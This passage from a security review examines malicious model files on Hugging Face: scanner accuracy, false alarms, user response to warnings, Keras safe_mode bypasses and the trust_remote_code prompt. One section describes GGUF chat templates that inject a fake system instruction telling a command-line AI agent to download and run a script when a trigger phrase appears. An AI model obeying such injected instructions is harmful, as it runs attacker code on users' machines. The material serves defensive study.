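Many of the 41 appear to be demonstrations by security researchers, with names that include "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept). Files built to get past a scanner tend to get past it, so these results don't show that Hugging Face misses five out of six attacks. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. Hugging Face had flagged one of those, which collected information about the computer and sent it to outside addresses.

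The model that Hugging Face had not flagged gave an outsider remote control of the computer that loaded it. It was presented as a language model that should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was only 10 kilobytes. The publisher had packed it in an old PyTorch container that researchers had already used to get past hub scanners. It had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times when ModelShield found it.

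When Ali and Case ran PickleScan themselves, it caught 23 of the 41. Hugging Face's results differed even though it also uses PickleScan. The hub may have run an older version or selected different files to open.

ModelShield can't detect harmful code that doesn't run during the test. In a sample of 10,000 models, Ali and Case checked everything that four conventional scanners had flagged and confirmed eight malicious models, of which ModelShield had found five. The full set therefore probably contains more than 41 malicious models.

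Running models also takes longer. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with less than a tenth of a second for PickleScan. Even so, one copy can process about 4,900 models a day, not counting download time, so a handful of machines could probably check each day's new models. Later commits would add to the work, and ModelShield's tests left out files larger than 5 gigabytes.

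### Known payloads and takedowns

Scanners do much better on older attacks. Ali and Case also ran them on 84 malicious models that Kellas and colleagues had assembled for their own study. PickleScan flagged 79 and ModelScan 75, although many of the payloads were demonstrations that only printed a message. An attacker who reuses a common payload will probably trip at least one scanner. Scanning also covers many models. By April 2025, Protect AI had checked 4.47 million model versions on the hub, according to figures that Digregorio and colleagues cite.

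Hugging Face has often acted quickly when researchers report a malicious model. It removed the remote-control model within two days. Ali and Case kept ModelShield running until August 2026 and found another model that stole credentials. They found it three hours after its upload, and Hugging Face disabled access after they reported it.

Flagging a model does not seem to lead to its removal. All six models that Hugging Face had flagged were still online in September 2026, including the real malware that sent information about the computer to outside addresses. Ali and Case had also reported that malware to the company's security team. Twelve of the unflagged models were gone by then, but nine of those came from a single account, whose owner may have deleted them.

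## How often a warning is right

Some of Hugging Face's warnings are right. One of the two real-world malware samples from the ModelShield scan already had the label "unsafe" when Ali (2026) reported it in May in *Malicious ML Model Report*. But most files with a warning are harmless, and users can't tell which ones from the label alone.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless files that a scanner flags. A user who sees a warning needs to know the share of flagged files that are malicious, which also depends on how common malicious files are. Malicious files are rare on model hubs.

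### Harmless files with warnings

In their October 2026 study, Qin and colleagues also ran PickleScan on the 706 harmless files that they had inspected by hand. These were not a random sample, because they consisted of the 685 files without a valid scan result and the 21 labelled "unsafe". PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of the 706 (25.1%), including all 21 labelled "unsafe". Without those 21, it wrongly flagged 22.8%. On the researchers' full benchmark of 959 harmless files, the rate was 28.7%.

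These rates depend on what counts as a flag. About a quarter of the benchmark's harmless files come from a collection that Kellas and colleagues assembled. Ali and Case tested PickleScan on 252 harmless files from the same collection and counted 16 false alarms, or 6.3%. The 28.7% rate implies about 95 false alarms. Most likely, Qin and colleagues counted a file as flagged whenever PickleScan failed to recognise an import, while Ali and Case did so only when PickleScan considered an import dangerous.

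Hugging Face also has two levels of warning, "caution" and "unsafe". Among 8,859 pickle files in popular repositories that had a verdict, Qin and colleagues found 5,840 marked "safe", 2,998 marked "caution" and 21 marked "unsafe". A user who stopped at every warning would stop at about one file in three. Stopping only at "unsafe" would reduce that to about one in 420, but all 21 of those warnings were false alarms. No one has reported checking the 2,998 "caution" files, which include one from an NVIDIA repository with 1.5 million downloads a month. Malware is probably rarer in popular repositories than elsewhere, so warnings may be right more often on the rest of the hub.

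Many false alarms come from one Python function, `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name. Most of the 21 "unsafe" files are fine-tuned versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. YOLO files use `getattr` to fetch the function that runs the model's detection layer, but an attacker could use it to fetch `os.system`. PickleScan's report lists the import but doesn't show what the file does with it, so a user has to read the pickle to find out.

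*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) counted 3,775 uses of `getattr` in pickle models on Hugging Face and found no malicious ones. The other suspicious functions it lists for pickle models appeared 78 times in total. Taking `getattr` off the denylist would remove nearly all of these alarms, but it would also give attackers an obvious function to use.

JFrog (2025) examined all the models Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and reported that more than 96% were false positives. It also counted over 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including one with 3 million downloads a month, and argued that marking so many leads users to ignore the label. JFrog was announcing its own scanner as the remedy. In the upload test by Digregorio and colleagues, that scanner marked both harmless Lambda layers "unsafe".

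Ali and Case pooled the results of four scanners on a sample of 10,000 models. The scanners had flagged 565 models, and Ali and Case confirmed that eight of those were malicious, or about 1 in 71.

### Issues, demonstrations and attacks

By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. The company's scanner flags the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", on the grounds that an attacker can disguise harmful code as harmless. A Lambda layer that rescales an image can therefore count as an issue, so the totals don't show how many models were malicious.

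A flag of this kind may be accurate about what the file can do. Lan and colleagues report that ModelAudit and Fickling flagged all 50 groups of harmless test files that used custom instructions to restore objects. They count these as false positives, but note that a construct that could run code can matter for security even when the file is harmless. However, users usually want to know whether a file will do damage, which they can't learn from a "suspicious" label.

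Counts of malicious models are much smaller. Zhao and colleagues ran their detector for more than three months in 2024 on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The detector extracted suspicious code from model files, traced how data moved through that code, and matched it against patterns of known attacks. It found 91 malicious models among 705,991. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers.

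Some of the 91 were researchers' demonstrations, which can be hard to tell from attacks. One account published ten models that opened a reverse shell, with a note saying they were for research and warning against downloading them. Zhao and colleagues found that the models did connect to outside servers.

The latest count covers a different kind of attack. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 for the security project Malspark. The scan found five malicious repositories from two publishers, with 2,428 downloads in total.

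All five contained GGUF files, a single-file format people use mainly to run language models on their own computers. A GGUF file includes a chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. The usual software runs the template in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system. The attackers instead used the templates to add instructions the user never sees.

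One publisher, Mir2k, had uploaded two models with a Windows remote-control program hidden after the weights, where loading software does not read it. On 26 November, it changed their templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the hidden program if a user copied and ran it. When a trigger phrase appeared, the other publisher's template inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

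The 2,428 figure is a count of downloads, not of victims as the title suggests. Düzgün notes that Hugging Face does not count how many people downloaded a model. And anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got a version that did not yet include instructions for the user to run anything.

Attackers may also inflate download counts, because a high count makes a repository look trustworthy. In May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI release, carrying a program that steals passwords and other data, reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours. HiddenLayer, the security company that reported the malware, thought the number was probably inflated (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026).

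| Scan | What it covered | Malicious models found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 models on Hugging Face, 2024 | 91 | 1 in 7,760 |
| Ali and Case | 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, March to May 2026 | 41 | 1 in 2,560 |
| Ali and Case, continued | 224,164 models on Hugging Face, to August 2026 | 105 | 1 in 2,130 |
| Düzgün | 3,273,389 repositories, November 2026 | 5, all GGUF | 1 in 655,000 |

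The rates do not form a trend because each scan looked for different things. Ali and Case examined new uploads, before the hub or the publisher had much time to remove anything, and most of what they found was not real-world malware. Counting only the two real cases among the first 41 lowers their rate to 1 in 52,500. Düzgün's rate is the number of GGUF attacks divided by the number of all repositories, including those without a GGUF file.

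### From a flag to the odds of an attack

Bayes' rule combines a scanner's error rates with the share of files that are malicious to calculate how likely a flagged file is to be malicious. Suppose that 1 file in 10,000 is malicious, and that a scanner catches 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 25% of harmless ones. The first assumption is close to Zhao and colleagues' rate, the second to PickleScan's result on known attacks (79 of 84), and the third to its result on Qin and colleagues' 706 files.

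$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.25 \times 0.9999} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}600}$$

For example, if 100 files in a million are malicious, the scanner flags 95 of them, along with 249,975 of the 999,900 harmless files. A user who investigated every flag would find about one real threat per 2,600 files investigated.

The same scanner is much more reliable when it passes a file than when it flags one. It passes 749,925 harmless files and five malicious ones, so a passed file has about a 1 in 150,000 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the scan.

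Almost all flags would still be false under other estimates of how common malicious files are. At Ali and Case's higher rate of 1 malicious file in 2,560, about 1 flag in 675 would be real. If only real-world malware counts, the rate is 1 file in 52,500, and about 1 flag in 14,000 would be real.

Lowering the false positive rate helps far more. DITTO caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones. If 1 file in 10,000 is malicious, as before, a scanner with those rates would flag 100 malicious files and about 7,000 harmless ones in every million, so even then only about 1 flag in 71 would be real. The match with Ali and Case's pooled result is a coincidence.

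DITTO's accuracy depends on which language model makes the final judgement. When Qin and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1-nano, false alarms fell from seven to three, but DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. The default version raised 20 false alarms over three runs. In 7 of them, the language model identified nothing malicious in its explanation but still gave a verdict of "likely malicious".

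### Attackers who test their files first

The figure of 1 in 150,000 is based on scanners having a 95% chance of catching each malicious file, but an attacker can lower that chance. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling are free to download, and Ali and Case assume in their threat model that attackers run static scanners on a file before publishing it. If a scanner flags the file, the attacker can alter it and try again at no risk.

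The table uses the same assumed rate of 1 malicious file in 10,000 and the same 25% false positive rate, and varies only the share of malicious files that the scanner catches.

| Malicious files caught | Real threats among flagged files | Risk in a passed file |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as on known attacks | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 150,000 |
| 56%, as on the 41 models ModelShield found | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 17,000 |
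| None, because every attacker tests first | None | 1 in 7,500 |

In the last row, a file that passes the scan is slightly more likely to be malicious than one picked at random, because the scanner flagged a quarter of the harmless files and none of the malicious ones.

Not every attacker tests this carefully, and the 56% is probably too pessimistic for ordinary malware, because researchers built many of the 41 models to get past scanners. But the attackers who do test are likely to be more capable, so a "safe" label is least informative for the most dangerous files.

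### When it is rational to ignore a warning

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users who reject security advice are usually making a sensible trade. Following the advice takes everyone some effort every day, but it benefits only the few people who would otherwise have become victims. Security specialists, by contrast, often attribute ignored warnings to laziness or ignorance.

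Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year, and each victim spends ten hours cleaning up. The average loss is a tenth of an hour per user per year. Advice that prevented the attack completely would have to take less than about one second a day, or it would waste more time than the attack. In general, if advice lowers a user's chance of harm by $\Delta p$ and the harm costs $H$, following it makes sense only when

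$$\text{cost of following the advice} < \Delta p \cdot H$$

Herley's example closest to model scanning is the browser warning about a website's security certificate, the file that proves the site's identity. He found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. Legitimate sites set off the warnings when their certificates expired or contained the wrong name. Phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords, almost never did, because they generally used no certificate. An attacker who tests a model against PickleScan has the same effect on its warnings, because the scanner no longer flags the attack but still raises false alarms.

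In the Bayes example, if inspecting a flagged pickle takes half an hour (another assumption), finding one real threat among 2,600 flags takes about 1,300 hours, or some eight months of full-time work. A developer who expects an attack to mean a few days of wiping a laptop and replacing passwords would be right to skip the inspections. At 1 real threat in 71 flags, the search takes about 35 hours, which is much closer to the time lost in an attack. Choosing another model takes less time than inspecting the file, but it helps only if a suitable one exists without a flag.

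Herley wrote that much of the advice is beneficial but that following it takes more effort than the benefit justifies. He added that specialists make it look better by describing worst-case harm rather than the average harm users experience. His argument also depends on users having a fair idea of the odds. In an experiment on how rationally people make such choices, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, told participants the risk that someone would break into their simulated bank account before asking them to decide on extra protection, whereas a "caution" label on a model doesn't include the odds of harm.

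The strongest reply is that a developer who ignores a flag saves the half hour of inspection, while the employer and its customers bear most of the loss if the file is malicious. Ignoring the flag can then be rational for the developer and still a bad decision overall. Herley's examples come largely from online banking, where total losses were small and the bank usually refunded the customer. A developer's computer, however, may hold the keys to an employer's servers, source code and customer data. With 1 real threat in 2,600 flags, inspection is worthwhile once the damage from a break-in exceeds the value of 1,300 hours of a developer's time. The theft of customer records could easily do that much damage, though a stolen laptop password won't.

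Hugging Face's own breach in July 2026 shows that a breach can affect users as well as the company, however the attacker gets in. Hugging Face had to replace its affected credentials, hire outside investigators and report the breach to the police. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

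## How labels and warnings change what users believe and do

Hugging Face shows its labels on web pages. Scan reports are under the "Files and versions" tab of each model's page, according to Hugging Face's security guide for the Dell Enterprise Hub, its service for companies that run models on Dell hardware. A developer who copies a line of code from a tutorial may never visit that page, because the code downloads the model by name.

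### Scan results in the download tools

Transformers and the hub's command-line tool both use a function called `hf_hub_download` to fetch files. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* lists the function's settings, such as which revision to fetch and where to store it, and the errors it can raise, such as for a missing repository or a lost connection. Neither list mentions malware scanning. As documented, the function doesn't report a file's label and has no option to refuse a flagged file.

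The command-line tool doesn't add a warning. In the examples in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* guide, `hf download` shows a progress bar and prints the file's location. With the `--dry-run` option, it lists the files it would download and their sizes. The list for GPT-2, an older language model, includes `model.safetensors` and `pytorch_model.bin`, both 548.1 megabytes. The second stores the weights in pickle format, but a user would have to know that already. By default, the tool prints a yellow warning when a newer version of itself is available, so Hugging Face already has a way to warn people who never visit the website.

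A program can get scan results if it asks for them separately. These lines request the status of a whole repository:

```python
from huggingface_hub import model_info

info = model_info("some-user/some-model", securityStatus=True)
print(info.security_repo_status)
```

Another function, `get_paths_info`, returns the results for individual files when the user sets `expand=True`. The expanded request takes more work for the server, so each page contains 50 items instead of 1,000.

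With a few more lines of code, a developer could stop the download whenever the status is unsafe. The check would need a rule for files without a verdict, and it should pin the revision so that the program downloads the version it checked. But a developer who writes this check is already worried about malicious models.

Companies can block models for their staff, though not always by label. Organisations on the hub's Enterprise Plus plan can block a type of repository, a publisher or a single repository, according to Hugging Face's *Network Security* guide, which describes no rule based on scan results. Cloudsmith sells a service that sits between a company and public sources of software, and its *Extend EPM policies to Hugging Face artifacts* shows how to write a rule that catches models flagged by any of the hub's scanners. Hugging Face is developing a similar product, Model Gateway, with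 its own blocking rules and malware scanning. In each case, someone at the company has to set up the rule.

### A survey of developers' confidence

Developers who never see a label may still know that Hugging Face scans its models. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed machine-learning practitioners to find out how such safeguards affect their confidence. They recruited people through social media and direct contact with professionals in universities and companies, without mentioning that the study was about security. Sixty-two people took part, and the results cover the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI, 9 in cybersecurity and 11 in related fields.

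Participants saw four short scripts that load a model, two using Keras and two using PyTorch. The Keras scripts differed only in the `safe_mode` setting, which is meant to block Lambda layers containing untrusted code, and the PyTorch scripts differed only in the `weights_only` setting. Participants rated their comfort with each script from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for any discomfort, either in their own words or from a list that included ethical concerns, biased data and cybersecurity risks.

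| Setting in the script | Average comfort | Participants worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Digregorio and colleagues compared each person's two ratings using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size. Both increases were statistically significant, with a large effect for `safe_mode` (p = 3.14 × 10⁻⁹, effect size 0.87) and a moderate one for `weights_only` (p = 0.0054, effect size 0.42).

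Some of the extra comfort is justified, because both settings block attacks that would otherwise work. But the participants' comfort didn't match the risk well. With protection off, a malicious file can run any code in either framework, yet far more participants worried about Keras. The names probably explain part of this, since `safe_mode=False` sounds risky while `weights_only=False` looks like a technical choice about what to load. With protection on, participants were more comfortable with Keras, although its setting lets a file describe a whole model, which gives an attacker more to exploit. They may have had a good reason to be wary of the PyTorch script, since the researchers told them they would have to supply the model's code separately, possibly from a shared source.

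Cybersecurity specialists were more sceptical. Eight participants still worried about code execution with `safe_mode` on. Four of them were cybersecurity specialists, and the other four were among the 44 participants from other fields.

In the survey, 39 of the 53 participants (74%) also said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face.

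These results come from a small group of volunteers, and Digregorio and colleagues call them indicative rather than representative. Showing people two scripts that differ by one word also draws attention to that word. In ordinary work, a developer may not see the setting because current versions of both frameworks turn it on by default. The larger problem is that the survey measured stated comfort, not behavior. People may check who published a model even when they feel comfortable, or load it despite feeling uneasy because a deadline is close.

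### Flaws in safe_mode

The three Keras exploits in the upload test all worked with `safe_mode=True`. Keras's newer file format is a ZIP archive that includes a text description of the model's layers. Keras imports the code for each layer named in the description. In one exploit, the description named `subprocess.run`, a Python function that starts other programs. Keras checked that `subprocess.run` was a function but not that it was a layer, and ran it while building the model. Keras 3.9 fixed the flaw by restricting imports to a short list of trusted modules, mostly its own.

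Digregorio and colleagues then found an attack that used only Keras's own modules. A Lambda layer called an internal function that turned safe mode off, so the file could then load more code without protection. JFrog independently found a related way around the fix. OSV, a public database of software flaws, rates this bypass 8.8 out of 10 for severity (*GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3*, 2025).

The remaining exploit used HDF5, an older model format that Keras can still open. When Keras opened an HDF5 model, it ignored `safe_mode=True` without telling the user. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) describes the result as arbitrary code execution.

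Google's open-source security team, which handles reports about Keras, declined to fix the HDF5 flaw. It told Digregorio and colleagues that it would no longer treat `safe_mode` as a security boundary, a barrier meant to stop attackers. "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection," the team wrote. It also said it did not speak for the Keras developers, who fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3.

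Researchers have repeatedly found ways around Keras's `safe_mode` setting. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) describes a crafted model that runs an attacker's commands despite `safe_mode=True`, even when Keras loads it directly from Hugging Face. RedGem's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras_CVE-2026-1462* reports that one type of layer in Keras 3.13.0 could load an attacker's TensorFlow model, whose code executed when the user ran the model.

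With `safe_mode` on, an up-to-date version of Keras still blocks many attacks, so it is better to leave it on. But many users don't have an up-to-date version. Keras 3.9.0 was the most downloaded version in the three weeks after its release in March 2025, but the next two, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads, were both from 2023. The survey's participants gave `safe_mode` a comfort score of 7.8, although Google's security team advises people not to rely on it.

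### How often people heed browser warnings

Studies of browser warnings offer better evidence about behaviour because researchers watched what people did after seeing one. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people in a laboratory study. Some saw an active warning, which interrupted them and required a choice, and others saw a passive warning, which did not block the page. Of those who saw active warnings, 79% heeded them, but only one participant heeded the passive warning. Hugging Face's labels are passive, since a user can download a flagged file without responding to them.

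Interrupting people does not always work either. In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues asked 100 people to find information on several websites, including their own bank's and a university library's. The researchers made the browser show a warning about the site's security certificate. Participants could do each task another way, such as by phoning the bank. Twenty people saw each of the five warning designs.

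On the bank's site, 90% of participants ignored the warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7. Firefox 3 made the warning harder to dismiss, and 55% ignored it. The researchers' own single-page design explained the risk more clearly, and 45% ignored it. On the library's site, where participants had less to lose, 80% ignored that same design. A clearer warning seems to have helped people judge when the risk mattered.

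Akhawe and Felt (2013) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Alice in Warningland*. They used anonymous data from Chrome and Firefox on more than 25 million warnings shown during ordinary browsing. The table shows how often users continued to the site despite the warning.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

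The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sunshine and colleagues tested only certificate warnings, which people also ignored most often in the field data. As Herley argued, these were nearly always false alarms, so ignoring one was usually the right decision. People in a laboratory may also trust the researchers to keep them safe, or feel obliged to finish the task. The browsers had also changed by 2013.

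The difference between Chrome and Firefox in the field data suggests that the design of a warning affects what users do. Firefox required more clicks to get past a certificate warning, and it saved the user's decision by default. Chrome showed the warning again on later visits, so its users saw more warnings about sites they had already decided to trust. The two browsers may also attract different kinds of people, so design may not explain the whole gap.

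Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports that the researchers failed to make the new warning easy to understand, but nearly 30% more of all users stayed away from the flagged site. The researchers credited the layout, which made the safe choice the most prominent. A warning can apparently change what people do without teaching them much about the risk.

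### What repetition does to attention

People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) measured this by having participants dismiss the same pop-up message either a few times or many times before its text changed. With an ordinary pop-up, the share of participants who responded to the new text was a third as high after many repetitions as after a few.

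The researchers also tried designs meant to hold people's attention. Some of these lost their effect with repetition as well, but two that forced participants to interact with the text that had changed kept their effect.

Users can quickly stop paying attention to warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in areas that process images dropped sharply after only the second viewing, but it fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing. Brain activity is an indirect measure of attention and doesn't show whether someone would heed a warning.

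Hugging Face marks about a third of popular pickle files "caution", so users who look at many of them will see the label often. A more eye-catching design might delay habituation, but it would also make users spend more time on false alarms.

### Warnings inside a programming library

Most browser users are not developers, and developers who load models are usually looking at a code editor or a terminal. For *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues modified a Python encryption library to print a warning when a developer's code used a weak method. The warning explained the problem and, where possible, proposed replacement code.

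In a controlled online experiment with 53 developers, the security warnings made participants' code significantly more secure, and 73% of those who received a warning fixed the problem.

Model loading is a harder case because malware scanners often can't determine whether a file is malicious, and the user may have no equivalent model to switch to. An encryption library can detect a weak method with near certainty, and the fix may be a change to a line or two. The participants were also doing a short programming task for a study, not work their employers were waiting for.

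### How hub labels compare

Gorski and colleagues' warning appeared when the developer ran the insecure code, and the browser warnings appeared before the page opened. Hugging Face's labels can reach someone who is choosing a model on the website, but not someone whose program is about to load one. A colleague of the person who chose the model may run that program, or an automated server may run it every night.

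A warning also helps more when it identifies the problem. The encryption library showed developers which part of their code was weak, but PickleScan's list of imports often doesn't identify what is wrong, as when it lists `getattr`.

Even security professionals can be unsure what to do about a label. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, asked in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, how to contest an "unsafe" warning on its models, one of which rates the severity of software flaws. The person who replied wasn't sure of the procedure and quoted the disclaimer from the hub's pickle guide.

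Users also need a safer alternative. The encryption library supplied replacement code, and a browser lets the user go back. For a flagged pickle, the most useful alternative would be a safetensors version of the same weights. But transformers already loads that version by default when it is available, so most users who see a warning would be loading from a repository that doesn't have one. The warning could suggest a trustworthy conversion or a similar model from another publisher.

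By these standards, labels are a weak way to influence behaviour. Hugging Face could improve the timing by having its download function print a warning or stop when a file is marked "unsafe", but its scanners need to become more accurate first. Qin and colleagues found that this label was always a false alarm on popular pickle files. Terminal warnings on those files would interrupt many more people for no benefit, and some would learn to turn them off.

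### Could scanning make users less careful?

The survey raises the possibility that scanning does some harm, because people who feel safer on a hub that scans may load models they would otherwise have avoided. Researchers call this risk compensation. Digregorio and colleagues argue that labels such as "safe" can create misplaced trust, but they did not measure whether anyone took more risks as a result.

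A simple calculation shows how much extra risk-taking it would take to cancel the benefit of scanning. Let $c$ be the share of malicious files that the scanner flags, and $h$ the share of those flags that users heed. If people load as many models as before, harmful loads fall to $1 - hc$ of their earlier level. If they also load more unfamiliar models, by a proportion $g$, the benefit disappears when

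$$(1+g)(1-hc) = 1, \quad \text{or} \quad g = \frac{hc}{1-hc}$$

The table uses PickleScan's detection rates on known attacks (95%) and on the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found (56%). The shares of flags that users heed are assumptions.

| Flags that users heed | Increase in risky loading that cancels the benefit, if the scanner catches 95% | The same, if it catches 56% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,900% | 127% |
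| Half | 90% | 39% |
| One in ten | 10% | 6% |
| None | Any increase | Any increase |

This assumes that the extra models are as dangerous as the ones people already load, and it leaves out malicious models that Hugging Face removes. Scanning is very unlikely to do net harm if most users heed the flags, but it could if few users see them. For example, a developer who always downloads files through a program may know that the hub scans them and feel reassured, but doesn't see the warnings.

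However, scanning can't encourage much extra risk-taking if people would load unfamiliar models anyway. In *It's All About the Benjamins* (2011), Christin, Egelman and colleagues offered people online a small payment to download and run an unknown program. Of those who viewed the offer, 22% ran the program for one cent and 43% for a dollar. Participants with security software were slightly more likely to have malware on their computers. This is consistent with risk compensation, but some may have installed the security software because of an earlier infection.

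Hugging Face could learn more about whether people heed its labels from its own download records. If they do, downloads through the website should fall after a scanner changes an existing file's label to "unsafe". Downloads through programs would provide a rough comparison, because most of those users don't see the change, though some read a model's page before they write the code to download it.

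Risk compensation is harder to detect because it would appear in downloads of files that have no warning. Researchers would have to tell a random group of users about the scanning and then see whether those users loaded more models from unfamiliar publishers. They would also have to record whether users looked at the publisher's profile or read the code first, since extra downloads matter less if people still check what they load.

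## Why users switch on the remote code flag

If a repository needs custom code and the user hasn't set `trust_remote_code`, the transformers library stops and asks for permission. Unlike a scan label, this interrupts a developer who loads a model from a program. Few repositories on Hugging Face contain custom code, so many developers rarely see this request. Those who see it have usually picked a model already, and switching on the flag is the quickest way to get it running.

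### What the user sees

As of July 2026, the prompt in the source code for Hugging Face's transformers library begins with the repository's name and the statement that it "contains custom code which must be executed to correctly load the model". It then gives a link to the repository and a tip that users can "avoid this prompt in future" by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. It ends with the question "Do you wish to run the custom code? [y/N]". Pressing Enter without typing anything counts as no.

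The user has 15 seconds to answer. If the time runs out or the answer is no, loading fails with an error that repeats the link and asks the user to switch on the flag. Few people can open a link, find the right file and read it in 15 seconds, so a user who tries to check the code before answering will probably come back to this error. The error appears without any question on Windows, which doesn't support the timer, or if the program has set the flag to `False`.

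An older version of the message, which appears in the Hugging Face forum thread *Trying to convert DeepSeek-R1 into onnx*, put more emphasis on reading the code. It included the instruction "Make sure you have read the code there to avoid malicious use", followed by advice to set the flag "to remove this error". The current message mentions only that the user "can inspect" the repository. Hugging Face still asks users to "always verify the content of the modeling files" in its security policy for transformers, but users don't see that policy when they answer the prompt.

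Many users never consider whether to switch on the remote code flag because they copy code that already sets it. In its guide to loading models, Hugging Face advises "extra precaution" with custom models and then gives an example with `trust_remote_code=True`. Sample code on model pages can also include the flag without a warning. When the user runs the copied line, the library downloads and runs the model's custom code, and the model works.

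Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio, has a slightly more helpful error message than transformers. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) quotes the message, which names the Python file and links directly to it. The transformers message links to the repository's front page, so the user has to work out which files would run.

With `trust_repo=False`, PyTorch Hub also asks the user to confirm before it runs a repository's code. PyTorch's tests check that an empty answer stops the load with the error "Untrusted repository". In the code change that introduced the setting, *torch.hub security improvement*, the default was only a warning that users would later have to authorise each repository.

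Unlike transformers, PyTorch Hub saves a user's approval by adding the repository to a list of trusted ones on their machine. PyTorch also trusts four GitHub owners by default, including `pytorch` and `facebookresearch`. Saving approvals spares users repeated prompts, which would make them pay less attention. But an approval covers every version of the repository's code, including any changes the owner makes later.

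### A question without evidence

The transformers message is the same for a harmless repository and a malicious one. Seeing it therefore doesn't help a user tell them apart, as Bayes' rule shows when written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{message})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{message})} = \frac{P(\text{message} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{message} \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

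The message appears for every repository that needs custom code, so the first fraction on the right is 1 for this group. If 1 in 1,000 of these repositories is malicious, the risk is still 1 in 1,000 after the user reads the message.

Suppose the message also showed that the publisher's account was less than a day old, and this was true of half the malicious repositories and 2% of the harmless ones. The fraction would be 25, and the risk would rise to about 1 in 41. These numbers are invented, but they show that the helpful facts are those more common among attackers than among honest publishers.

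The message says that loading the model will run code. That is enough information to decide for someone who wrote the code or has other reasons to trust the publisher. Anyone else knows only that the model will load only if they agree.

Even when a prompt to allow remote code is new, the reason for it can be hard to determine. On the discussion page of a DeepSeek coding model, AlexCheema, a member of a group that publishes models for Apple computers, reported that the prompt had started to appear although the model used to load without it. A colleague couldn't reproduce the problem. New code in the repository or a different library version could have caused the change, but only new code would be a reason for suspicion.

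Users who ask for help often get reassurance. In the hub discussion *How to use this without trust_code=True?*, ambrosemcduffy explained that they had sensitive company data and wanted to avoid the flag. Someone replied that the flag "does not result in your sensitive data being disclosed" and was necessary only because transformers didn't yet include the model's code. ambrosemcduffy thanked them. The reply may well have been true of that repository, but the flag lets custom code read any file the user can read, and nobody in the thread discussed what the code did.

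Developers disagree about whether setting the flag counts as real consent. In a discussion among diffusers users, *Security considerations for trust_remote_code=True*, one participant called it "soft" consent because people copy code from tutorials. Another replied that adding a specific argument is a deliberate act, and that nobody should put copied code into production without understanding it. That is good advice for careful developers, but it doesn't help much when the tutorial's author, rather than the developer, added the argument.

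### What developers write about the flag

Siddiq and colleagues analysed 612 online items about the remote code flag and PyTorch's `trust_repo`. They searched for the two names on Hugging Face's forum, PyTorch Hub's forum, GitHub and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The GitHub search returned more than 13,000 issues (bug reports or requests) and more than 4,000 pull requests (proposed code changes). The researchers kept only those with one of the names in the title.

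Two of the researchers then judged separately whether each item was relevant. An item that merely contained the flag in a piece of sample code didn't count. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.50. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

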